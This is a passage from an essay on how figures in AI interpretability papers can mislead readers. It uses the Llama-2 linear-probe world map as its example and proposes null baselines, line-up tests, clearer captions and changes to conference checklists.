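The accurate version of the chart worked best at first, but lower ratings were to be expected because people were then rating an accurate chart. When they rated the original charts a week later, all four corrections worked about equally well. The experiment therefore supports correcting a misleading design, but it doesn't show that an accurate chart has a more lasting effect than a written correction.

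Line-ups can test the effect of reference marks directly. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) describes showing the same data in several designs and comparing how often viewers find the real plot. Researchers could hide the Llama-2 map among maps from weaker sources, then show the maps with borders to one group of viewers and without borders to another. If the group that saw borders found the Llama-2 map less often, the borders would be making the weaker maps look too convincing.

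The argument for adding random examples to a gallery is mainly arithmetic, though Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that galleries for random directions can look meaningful, so the top ten examples prove little. In the earlier lighthouse example, 8% of the texts that activated the feature were about lighthouses. Ten randomly chosen activating texts would include 0.8 about lighthouses on average, and would include none roughly 43% of the time. A short random sample can therefore also mislead, by making a useful label look worthless. Authors should print the estimated share along with the examples, and base it on a few hundred texts.

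For animations, least squares suggests a null that needs only the R² of each layer. For a place at longitude *y*, in a dataset with mean ȳ and standard deviation *s*, plot

$$\hat{y}_{\text{null}} = \bar{y} + R^2(y - \bar{y}) + s\sqrt{R^2(1 - R^2)}\;z$$

where *z* is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Do the same for latitude, and keep each place's random numbers fixed so that its dot moves smoothly. As R² rises from frame to frame, this cloud will spread out into a world map with no network involved. Anything that the real animation shows beyond this, such as continents separating long before countries do, would be worth explaining. Still frames on fixed axes, each labelled with its layer, would let readers compare the two without relying on memory.

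The evidence on captions is mixed. Explaining both kinds of interval helped participants in the boulder experiment, but students in the courtroom experiment spent relatively little time on the caption of a brain scan. The word "decodable" is therefore safest in the figure's title, where readers are likely to see it before they interpret the dots.

### What conferences ask of figures

Conference rules barely address how figures shape readers' beliefs about models. The 2026 template from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires artwork to be "neat, clean, and legible" and recommends that captions be readable in black and white. Its sample caption includes the instruction "add a key take-away message". This helps hurried readers, but it also encourages authors to interpret the figure where they should describe it. The formatting rules for figures contain no instruction to identify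 marks that came from outside the model.

The template also contains a checklist, and NeurIPS rejects papers without it. Authors must say whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the results, and how far they expect those results to generalise. This question covers only the abstract and introduction, so a caption like "world models" could go unchecked. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a good reason, and one of the template's examples is that error bars would take too much computation.

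Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, traces how the conference's question about error bars grew. In 2023 the conference asked for error bars, for example across random seeds, or other information about statistical significance. In 2024 it added that authors should make clear which sources of variation the bars capture. Recht calls this "statistics creep", though he agrees that it is good to check whether a randomised method gives stable results. The added requirement seems worthwhile because authors often use the same mark for different quantities. In its *Reproducibility Checklist*, from a 2021 conference on language processing, ACL asks authors who report multiple experiments for summary statistics such as the mean, variance or error bars.

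Required null figures would compete with other content for space, since NeurIPS allows nine pages including figures. Authors could put them in the appendix, which has no page limit, but the template describes appendices as optional reading and says that experiments critical to the main claims don't belong there. If the interpretation of the main figure depends on a null figure, the two should be next to each other.

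### The Llama-2 map redrawn

The redesign starts with the claim in the title, which could change from "Spatial and temporal world models of Llama-2-70b" to "Coordinates decoded from Llama-2-70b by a linear probe". The caption would give the held-out R² of 0.91 and the median error in kilometres, and add that the map doesn't test whether the model uses these coordinates.

The next step is to draw the held-out predictions as dots of one colour on plain axes, with no borders, so that readers can judge for themselves how much of the world they recognise. A second panel adds the borders in pale grey and the continent colours, with a label such as "borders and colours added by the authors". Both panels should have the same axes and dot size, so that only the added marks differ.

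The third panel shows errors as lines from each predicted location to the true one. Lines for several thousand places would cover the page, so the panel should show only 200 places, chosen at random. If 5% of all predictions miss by a very long way, about ten such misses should appear in the sample. A small histogram would show the distribution of all the errors.

The figure should then show null baselines on the same axes. One panel should show a network of the same design with random weights that receives only the place names. Another should show static word embeddings, which also give a blurred map. A third should put every place at the centre of its country. This map has a higher R² than Llama-2-7B's, so it would show readers more clearly than a caveat could that a high score doesn't require any local detail.

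Gurnee and Tegmark's test with missing countries could supply the most informative panel, a single map in which each dot is placed by a probe trained without that dot's country. The borders would no longer make the result look better than it is, because the probe would have to place each country using only what it had learned from other countries.

The animation would become four still frames on fixed axes, each labelled with its layer and R², beside four frames of the null animation. All of this might take a full page. For a post on social media, two panels would be enough, with the decoded map on the left and the country-centre map on the right. They should be in one image file, so that anyone who reposts the decoded map also reposts the null.

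### Objections to the rules

Exploratory pictures help researchers find things they weren't looking for. Buja and colleagues warn that strict testing can lead to "missed discovery", in which analysts never learn that an unexpected pattern exists. Wickham and colleagues likewise warn against "rampant skepticism". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework for a similar reason. This reasoning seems right for a plot on a researcher's own screen, or one that a paper clearly presents as a source of ideas, but it is a poor defence for a figure that opens a paper and presents its main claim.

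The rules need not slow exploration much. *nullabor* (Cook, Wickham and colleagues, 2020) is free software that makes line-ups, and many computational nulls require no retraining. The hardest part of a line-up is finding viewers who haven't seen the real plot. Authors can take the test themselves only once, and only before they look at their results.

A more serious difficulty is that authors can choose a null that is too easy to beat. If they shuffled the coordinates among all the places and retrained the probe, the held-out dots would gather in a shapeless cloud near the centre. Any viewer would pick out the real map, but this would show only that the activations contain some information about location. Critics can make the opposite mistake and choose a null that is too hard to beat. Altmeyer and colleagues gave their untrained network noisy coordinates, so its recognisable map is weak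 evidence about a model that receives only names.

A null can also be useless for technical reasons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations among the cheap options. A rotation replaces the table of activations *A* with *AQ*, where *Q* is a rotation matrix. The ridge formula then gives the weights *Q*ᵀ*Ŵ* instead of *Ŵ*, so the predictions are

$$AQ\,Q^\top \hat{W} = A\hat{W}$$

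Rotating the activations can't test a linear probe, because a probe refitted to the rotated activations makes exactly the original predictions. Every null map would match the real one, and the p-value would be 1 however good the probe was. Rotation is a sensible null for a claim about single neurons, such as Gurnee and Tegmark's space neurons, because it mixes the neurons together.

No rule can guarantee a fair choice of null, but authors can make an unfair one easier to spot by saying which explanation each null is meant to rule out and including at least one that a critic would choose. They should also pick the printed example of each null at random from those they generated, since the messiest of 20 would make any real figure look good.

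Too much caution can also mislead readers. After the corrections in the bar-chart experiment, participants gave lower ratings to the differences in accurate charts too. Readers who see many warnings and nulls may start to discount good figures as well as bad ones. Sound results can also look like failures if readers misunderstand the comparison. In the experiment on parts of speech, most of BERT's layers didn't beat the random networks, but the researchers stress that those layers still contain information about parts of speech, much of which was already in the input and survived the random layers. Comparing the layers with random networks shows what training added, so a caption that says only "not significant" would mislead readers about what the activations contain.
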